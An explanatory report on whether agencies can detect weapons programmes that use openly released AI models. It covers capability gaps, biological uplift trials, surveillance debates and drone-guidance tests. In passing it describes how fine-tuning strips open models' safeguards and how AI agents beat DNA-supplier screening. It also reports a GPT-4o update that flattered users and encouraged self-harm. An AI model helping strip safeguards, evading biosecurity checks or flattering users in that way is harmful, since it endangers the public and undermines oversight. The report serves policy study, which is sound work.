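# Can intelligence agencies detect secret weapons programmes that use openly released AI?

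## Open models, weapons programmes and how intelligence agencies find them

An illicit weapons programme is an organised effort by a state, a group or an individual to obtain a weapon that law or treaty forbids them. Governments rely on their intelligence agencies to find these programmes, usually with help from police, customs officers and international inspectors. The weapons considered here are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and guided conventional weapons such as drones and rockets. Purely digital attacks are a separate problem because they leave no materials or workshop to find.

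Some very capable AI models are now free to download, and anyone who runs one on a private computer can ask it about weapons without any company seeing the question. Intelligence agencies can use stronger models than the public can download. Whether they can find a secret weapons programme in time depends partly on AI and partly on what the weapon takes to build, who is building it, and where they can look.

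### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can log questions, refuse them and ban users. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still run and modify it, which is what matters for misuse.

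Developers of closed models train them to decline harmful requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

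Anyone who downloads a model can remove most of this protection. The filters are separate programs, so someone running their own copy can leave them out. The refusals are part of the weights, but a user can alter those by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant design can at most make the job laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. CAISI added that users who host an open model themselves can get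 round its safeguards, however robust they are.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable defence, since a model cannot be prompted to reveal what it never learned. Casper's co-author Kyle O'Brien and others filtered biological-risk material out of a training set, and the resulting model had much less knowledge of the subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the method's effectiveness seems to depend heavily on how a developer carries it out.

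Developers cannot recall an open model after releasing it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Removing a model from a website makes it harder to obtain but does not affect existing copies. Licence terms are also a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

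Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can keep logs of how they are used, much as the developer of a closed model does. Copies that run on private hardware are harder for an agency to detect.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models trail closed ones by months. Analysts usually measure the gap by taking an open model's test scores and finding the date when a closed model first did as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack, including a 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, and the newest one on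 hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), who compared scores on a broad index of ability on 3 December 2026.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January 2026 | 4 |
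| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | About 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | About 6 |

The three-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was closer to two months when the company released the weights on 4 November. Such a lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so single measurements fluctuate, but the longer trend is clearer. In 2024 Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025 its average estimate had fallen to about three months, and it has changed little since. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to the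 range in the table.

The true gap may be somewhat greater. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which is harder to do for private tests. Raschka also compares open models only with closed models on general release, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. However, AISI cautions that it probably underrated the open models slightly, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them.

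None of these estimates measures how much a model helps with building a weapon. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other skills, and a general index is only a rough measure of how well models give laboratory or workshop advice. In the test on Epoch AI's list that comes closest to practical work, models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. Open models were about seven months behind on this test in September 2026.

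The largest open models also need server-class machines, which a state or a well-funded group can buy but most individuals cannot. Smaller models run on a good gaming computer, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models of that size matched the best AI from a year earlier or less. A lone user working entirely in private would therefore probably have weaker help than the table suggests, though not by much. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. For weapons, the same reasoning would give governments roughly three months to a year between when a closed model gains a dangerous skill and when somebody can use that skill unobserved.

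### The stages of a weapons programme

A weapons programme needs much more than advice. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, follows weapons development from research through acquisition and production to weaponisation and delivery. For detection, it is useful to start a step earlier, with intent, when a person or government decides to seek a weapon. They then need to know how to make it. They also need materials, which may be a pathogen, precursor chemicals, uranium, a radioactive source or a set of motors and explosives, and the equipment to handle them. Finally, they have to produce the agent or device, test whether it works and deliver it to a target.

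Which stage is hardest depends on the weapon. For a nuclear bomb, it is getting the material, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes an industrial plant. Biological agents multiply, so a programme can start from a tiny sample in an ordinary room, and the harder parts are skill and delivery. A radiological device spreads radioactive material that already exists in hospitals and industry. A drone builder can buy most of the parts in a shop. Programmes also take the stages out of order. A state may build up its equipment for years before it decides on a weapon, and a small group may skip testing and discover only during the attack that the device does not work. Bajema and Zarka stress that after a programme acquires dangerous material, delivering it and keeping control of it bring further technical problems.

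A chatbot affects the knowledge stage most directly, and researchers disagree about how much it can help there. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a welding manual gives the right current and speed, but a welder learns from practice what a good pool of molten metal looks like.

Materials raise a different difficulty because many are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful uses and weapons uses. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and the German army released the same gas against Allied troops at Ypres in 1915. An agency that learns of a chlorine purchase can infer very little from it without knowing who the buyer is and what they want it for.

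### Individuals, groups and states

An individual has little money and only their own skills, which limits what they can build. They also have no accomplices to inform on them and few messages for anyone to intercept. An open model could suit such a person particularly well, because they can get advice without the risk that a human adviser would report them to the police. An organised group can pool skills and money and divide the work, but it has to recruit, pay and communicate, and each of these exposes it to detection. A state has laboratories, trained staff and a budget. Its borders, secrecy laws and counter-intelligence service help it hide weapons work, which it can also run inside a genuine civilian institute. A state with its own specialists probably gains less from a model's advice than an amateur does, though it may value being able to ask questions without a foreign company seeing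 them. These categories can overlap, as when a government arms a militia or a scientist in a state laboratory acts alone.

A weapons programme requires intent as well as capability. Bajema and Zarka argue that discussions of AI often overlook intent and tend to assume that anyone who could build a weapon would. Because very few historical cases exist to study, they relied on the judgement of specialists who advise governments, gathered through a survey, interviews and a workshop. They concluded in September 2025 that AI had changed this field gradually but had not yet revolutionised it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion is now more dated than the point about intent.

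### What makes a programme illicit

Whether an activity is legal depends largely on its purpose, because materials such as chlorine have both peaceful and military uses. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the same approach to toxic chemicals, allowing their use in industry, medicine and research. Its members set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whereas the biological treaty has none. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India, Israel and Pakistan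 never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

These treaties place their duties on states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 and binding on all UN members, requires each country to prohibit individuals and groups from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Each country must also control the related materials. No comparable treaty bans radiological weapons, or drones and rockets as such. Governments rely on criminal law covering radioactive material, explosives and arms to act against private builders. A state may generally build conventional drones and rockets lawfully unless UN sanctions forbid it.

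### How agencies look for a programme

An agency therefore has to learn what people intend to do as well as what they own, and some sources reveal intent better than others. Human sources, such as recruited agents, defectors, or a worried colleague or relative, can reveal it directly, but they can also lie or be mistaken, and a lone plotter may have confided in nobody. Intercepted calls and messages often show who contacted whom, and also what was said if encryption doesn't hide it. Satellite and aircraft images are good for spotting reactors, missile ranges and new construction, but poor for telling one ordinary laboratory building from another.

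Financial records include payments, customs declarations and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. They show who bought what, but seldom why. Public information includes scientific papers, company registers and social media posts. Because anyone can read it, it is easy to collect, but also easy for a careful adversary to control. Agencies also use instruments that measure physical effects, such as radiation detectors and seismometers that pick up underground nuclear tests.

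A question to a closed model crosses a network, as a communication does, and can leave a record with a company. Running an open model on a private machine avoids both. Agencies can still find the purchases, the colleagues and the workshop, and analysts combine such evidence. An order for laboratory equipment means little by itself, but it means much more if the buyer is a firm with no customers and its director has been writing to friends about poison.

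Detecting a programme, which means concluding that it exists, is only part of the task. Attribution means establishing who is behind it, which can be difficult when a front company has done the buying. Warning means telling the people who can act, early enough and with enough confidence that they do act. Disruption is any lawful or covert action that then stops or delays the programme, such as an arrest, a seized shipment or sabotage. An agency may be certain that somebody is buying parts for a weapon but not know who, or know who but lack evidence that a court would accept. The time available also varies. A state's nuclear programme usually takes years, long enough for diplomacy and sanctions, while a small group converting shop-bought drones may need only weeks.

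## Three answers to whether detection can work

Some researchers expect agencies to find weapons programmes even when the builders' AI runs on a private machine, because making a weapon still leaves traces and AI helps analysts notice them. Others expect agencies to miss the most dangerous programmes, which small teams could run quietly. Civil liberties groups object that surveillance broad enough to catch such teams would be unlawful or would do more harm than it prevented. Their objection is about what governments should do, so it is compatible with either prediction.

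### The case that detection can work

The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian set out much of this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They begin by pointing out that violence is hard to carry out. A model can organise information and suggest fixes for problems, but a group that wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials, practical skill and people who can work together. Untrained attackers often fail even at much simpler tasks.

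A group has to experiment to get past these limits, and extensive experiments give an agency more chances to infiltrate or watch the group. Byman and Subrahmanian think this helps explain why most terrorists are conservative about technology. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

AI also relieves the shortage of analysts. Software can transcribe and translate phone calls, pick out suspicious purchases and unusual travel, and connect records from separate databases far faster than people can. Agencies may also have closed models that are some months ahead of anything a plotter can download. CSIS expects a long contest in which each side adapts to the other and AI makes low-level attackers modestly more competent.

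That argument mainly concerns groups and individuals. For states, Annett (2026) argues more cautiously in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that pattern recognition could help check whether countries are keeping to the treaty, provided the systems are purpose-built and open to audit. Annett says people would still have to judge whether a country had broken it.

In a narrower version of the case, governments would watch goods instead of people, concentrating on chokepoints, which are steps that most programmes must pass through and few suppliers control. Someone who needs made-to-order DNA has to get it from a supplier, even if their conversations with a model are private. Chokepoint controls therefore work as well against users of open models as against users of closed ones, and they collect little information about people who never buy the controlled goods. *When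 is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, argues that much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make biological weapons. The approach is less effective against drones, because hobbyists buy the same parts.

Critics doubt that agencies' data will contain the evidence the agencies most need. AI systems work with information that somebody can write down or measure, as the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum points out, and they are no use for assessing the tacit knowledge that mattered in past biological weapons programmes. An agency could have a full list of a laboratory's purchases and still not know whether its staff could make a working biological agent.

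Chokepoints can also become less effective. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes DNA screening as "increasingly insufficient", because AI design tools can produce dangerous proteins that most commercial screening fails to recognise. Even the 2025 essay predicts that screening will no longer be enough once models can substantially speed up advanced weapons research.

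### The case that detection will miss the programmes that matter

An essay from the American Enterprise Institute compares the Unabomber, who spent 17 years making bombs by hand in a Montana shack, with possible successors who could question an open model and assemble a pathogen with off-the-shelf laboratory equipment. It concludes that policing and deterrence will no longer be enough as destructive power spreads to more people.

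*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy framework for biological risks from open models, gives the reasoning in more detail. Lack of expertise has been the main obstacle for would-be bioterrorists. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, it had money and motivation but used the wrong strain. AI is now making that expertise easier to get, and a builder who runs an open model unobserved can also train it further on specialist material. The physical work may go unnoticed too. In January 2026 police and the FBI raided an illegal biological laboratory in a Las Vegas house, about three years after officials learned of a possible link between the city and a similar site in California.

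Dual-use work also gives a secret programme cover, because even a small biotechnology company has lawful reasons to buy much of what a weapons builder would want.

People who hold this view also complain that nobody has planned a defence against misuse of open models. AI companies' safety plans rely heavily on refusals, monitoring and bans, which do not protect against copies that people run privately. Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open models.

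The best reply is that small attacks would probably come before large ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the median death toll in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people where it would otherwise have killed one. Governments would then panic and ban open models. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that perhaps nobody would attempt an attack between those two points. But it argues it is more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm governments.

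This reply is somewhat reassuring about how governments would behave after a first attack, but it does not show that an agency would find the next plot. A ban would hold back newer models, but the attackers' existing copies would still work.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what governments could do if mass destruction became easy. He imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering how to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail, because other people would make the same discovery, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Bostrom regards it as luck that the material for a real bomb is hard to produce. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nearly all so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat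 harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal by it. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Of the weapons considered here, a contagious pathogen is probably the only one that an individual or small group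 could use to cause harm on that scale.

Bostrom then considers the possible remedies. Stopping technological progress altogether is unrealistic. Changing people's motives might have to work on everyone, since a single attacker could be enough. Deterrence does not work on people who accept that they will be caught, and controls on materials do not work when the ingredients are widely available. That leaves preventive policing, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state do this.

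He gives the example of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret what the wearer was doing, and officers would review anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. It would take many years to build, so a government that waited until it clearly needed the system could be too late.

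Bostrom does not recommend building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and says he has not weighed the arguments on both sides. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as checks on biotechnology customers, background checks on laboratory staff, and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers. This is very close to the case for chokepoints, but he warns that these measures would help in only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

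The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also thought that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy, because it is hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that stronger government might prevent against those it might cause. His point about data predates today's AI models, so it is weaker evidence now than it was then. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might not make civilisation safer and could even increase the danger, while broad and rapid technological progress could reduce it.

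The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that oppression increases the number of would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, harsh surveillance would add to the group the authorities are looking for. However, his main example is fictional, and he does not estimate how large the effect might be. He would prefer governments to map future technologies to see which lines of research are dangerous.

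### The case against broad surveillance

Jeramie Scott (2026) makes the civil liberties case in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. He says companies and agencies already hold data from phones, apps, websites and number-plate readers that shows where people go, what they read and whom they know. Without a warrant, US agencies can buy such records and search Americans' messages that they collected while spying on foreigners. Agencies used to have too few people to sort through it all, but AI removes that limit and can also infer a person's religion, politics or medical history from the data. Scott expects agencies to secretly scrutinise more and more innocent people, particularly critics of the government. The Brennan Center for Justice in New York has campaigned for similar limits on warrantless searches,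 and Privacy International in London has challenged bulk surveillance in British and European courts.

Scott and CSIS largely agree about what AI makes possible, since both expect it to analyse more data than human analysts ever could. They also share some fears. CSIS warns that false positives could put innocent people under suspicion and that surveillance justified by security could grow into political monitoring. It still wants agencies to use these tools, with judicial review and independent audits.

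The legal objection and the objection about harm are separate. Scott complains that agencies get round constitutional protections through loopholes, which lets them argue that they are acting lawfully. Broad surveillance would be just as harmful whether Congress closed the loopholes or widened them. The law article summarised on TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, adds the longer-term concern that an authoritarian government could readily obtain the files that thousands of companies keep on everyone.

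Defenders of surveillance can reply with Bostrom's argument that a well-intentioned project begun in calm conditions might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Designers could require several independent parties to approve each use, and could release only the information an investigator needs. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's Panopticon, but asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty as well as the power to stop catastrophes. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and that technology companies seem to have done less harm with such knowledge than he would have predicted.

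Nielsen's idea is still a sketch, and it depends on later governments keeping the guarantees. Bostrom himself quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle once established and could come under the control of people who would misuse it.

### What each answer implies for releasing models

People who expect detection to work can accept the release of quite capable open models and spend money on screening and analysis instead. This position suits the technology companies behind *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter signed by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, among others. However, its case is mainly about competition and prosperity. By August, 235 companies had signed it (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach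 or misuse them too. Nvidia similarly said in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

People who expect detection to fail have a strong reason to act before release, because no one can withhold a model afterwards. Axios describes Anthropic as the clearest public sceptic of the most advanced open models. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company has never advocated a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes restrictions, most of which would apply only if the US government found the risk unacceptable. Özcan and colleagues want how open a model is to depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls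 for clear thresholds, better safeguards and more resilient societies.

Opponents of broad surveillance have a reason to like open models, because people can use them without a company or government reading what they write. They may also expect surveillance to miss a careful weapon builder, which gives them another reason to oppose it, since it would invade everyone's privacy without finding the weapons programme. Anyone who holds both views has to either accept some of the risk or seek protection elsewhere, by restricting the most dangerous models before release, controlling materials, or preparing vaccines and other defences.

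*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* comes close to accepting it. The essay estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a severe pandemic. It puts the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million, so its estimate equals one extra pandemic of that size every 300 years. The essay still advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases, because open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

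Some people argue that a country will eventually need much more surveillance unless it restricts open models. Bostrom's reasoning supports this if building a weapon becomes cheap, quick and hard to detect. China offers a partial precedent for governments responding to new technology with surveillance. Its leaders invested more in monitoring the internet after watching online revolts in Egypt and Tunisia, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*.

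However, the trade-off is weaker than it looks. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so restrictions on American developers would leave many capable models available. A ban on possessing them would require the authorities to inspect private computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Agencies also want bulk data for many purposes unrelated to weapons, so a country could restrict models and get the surveillance anyway. As long as builders still depend on a few suppliers, a government can watch those suppliers without monitoring everyone else.

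### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help to answer:

- How much practical skill can a model replace? CSIS expects laboratories, materials and experience to remain serious obstacles, while *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* expects good advice to remove the most important one.
- How long does a builder need between the first step that an outsider could notice and a usable weapon? Even a reliable warning is of little use if it arrives after the attack.
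- Can AI tell weapons work from lawful work without flagging more innocent people than investigators could check?
- Will small or failed attacks come first? The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine predictions about such an attack that events could prove wrong.
- Can courts and overseers keep a search for weapons builders from turning into a search for political opponents?
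- Would restrictions on release keep dangerous models from the people most likely to misuse them, or would those people simply download a foreign one?

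## What AI changes in a weapons programme and which traces remain

A person who asks an open model for help on a private computer no longer has to write to or recruit a specialist, either of which an agency could have detected. They still have to buy materials and do the physical work. AI can therefore hide more of a programme when more of it consists of knowledge and software. Researchers have measured AI's help most carefully in biology, where it helps a great deal with computer work but, so far, much less with laboratory work.

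### What novices managed in the laboratory

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI help than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine. By early 2025, models were scoring very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for the testing organisation METR (2026). The post's writer then helped run a trial to test whether such knowledge would help a beginner do laboratory work.

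For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

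Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus was one used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

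AI users did better on some of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was statistically significant. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

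So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted had guessed 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29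 people had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Those 29 may have been the most able participants, so giving everyone correct advice might not have brought the whole group up to 41%. But much of the failure came from bad advice, and advice improves with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A trial of mid-2025 models probably understates what a novice could now do with an open model, since the best open models long ago passed that level on general tests.

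### Newer models and laboratory robots

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from computer tasks. One 2026 study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the large laboratory trial and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and a weapons programme would presumably prefer to recruit people with more experience.

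The American developer Reflection ran a trial before releasing its Beam model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a workable protocol would need. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model makes novices materially more capable, but the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. It also had one extreme outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

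Models are also weaker at deciding what to do after an experiment than at explaining it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and compared the agents' next step with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the scoring criteria, which may slightly understate their ability because a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one. The agents' responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it, and someone working alone with a model would have nobody to supply such a hint.

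Robots could reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The researchers then ran scripts from an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can do some biological design work unaided, and suggests that laboratories may eventually automate much of the physical work too. However, buying a robot or renting time on one also leaves a trace.

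### Whether the missing skill can be put into words

The laboratory results add to a longer argument about tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that companies' safety tests rely too heavily on the concept. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They use these cases to list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can express these elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

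A beginner can fail even with accurate guidance. Participants in the laboratory trial had stronger models than these and still mostly failed, though partly because the models' advice was wrong. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult chemistry without a teacher, but he was one success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are harder to count.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that a protocol records only what its writers could put into words, and that it needs adapting to local water, equipment and staff. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, for example, had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but still needed five years and a visit from the original designers to produce it. Beginners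 also cannot tell when a model is wrong, as happened in the DNA task.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into physical skills such as handling a pipette, undocumented tweaks that an expert could explain if asked, and "communal" knowledge that draws on several specialties. According to the paper, AI is likely to help little with the first but could help a lot with the other two. Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal" more narrowly, for the shared know-how of a team that no single member holds and that largely disappears when the team breaks up. A model trained on many disciplines can plausibly replace a panel of specialists, but it is much less clear that it can replace a team that has spent years working on one machine.

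The two sides also consider different goals. Brent and McKelvey ask whether someone could produce a live virus, while Ouagrham-Gormley considers every step up to a working weapon, including producing the agent in quantity, keeping it stable and spreading it. Experienced state programmes have failed at those later stages. Those stages matter most for agents that do not pass from person to person, such as anthrax, and less for a contagious virus.

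The answer determines which traces an agency could find. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a serious biological programme still needs a group of people working together in person for a long time, with salaries, quarrels and colleagues who might reveal it. If Brent and McKelvey are right, it may need only one person and a series of ordinary-looking purchases.

### Drone guidance software

Much of the scarce skill in making guided weapons is in software, which an AI model can write directly. In September 2026 Anthropic tested how well models could write the flight code for a small simulated drone. Each model had a written brief, basic programming tools and a fixed number of test flights, and after each flight it received the data a human engineer would have. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares Anthropic's closed models with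 Kimi K3. Sonnet 5 is the weakest Anthropic model tested.

| Simulated task | Kimi K3 (open) | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 15% | 5% | 53% | 70% | 80% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 17% | 20% | 47% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Drop a payload within 5 metres of a fixed target | 83% | 92% | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all |
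| Drop a payload within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 53% | Under half | 69% | 77% | 76% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In a third test, the models had to fly a route while the satellite navigation signal failed or gave false positions. Kimi K3 did well with a clean signal but otherwise finished more than 100 metres from its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of its flights arrived within five metres. No model succeeded on the hardest setting.

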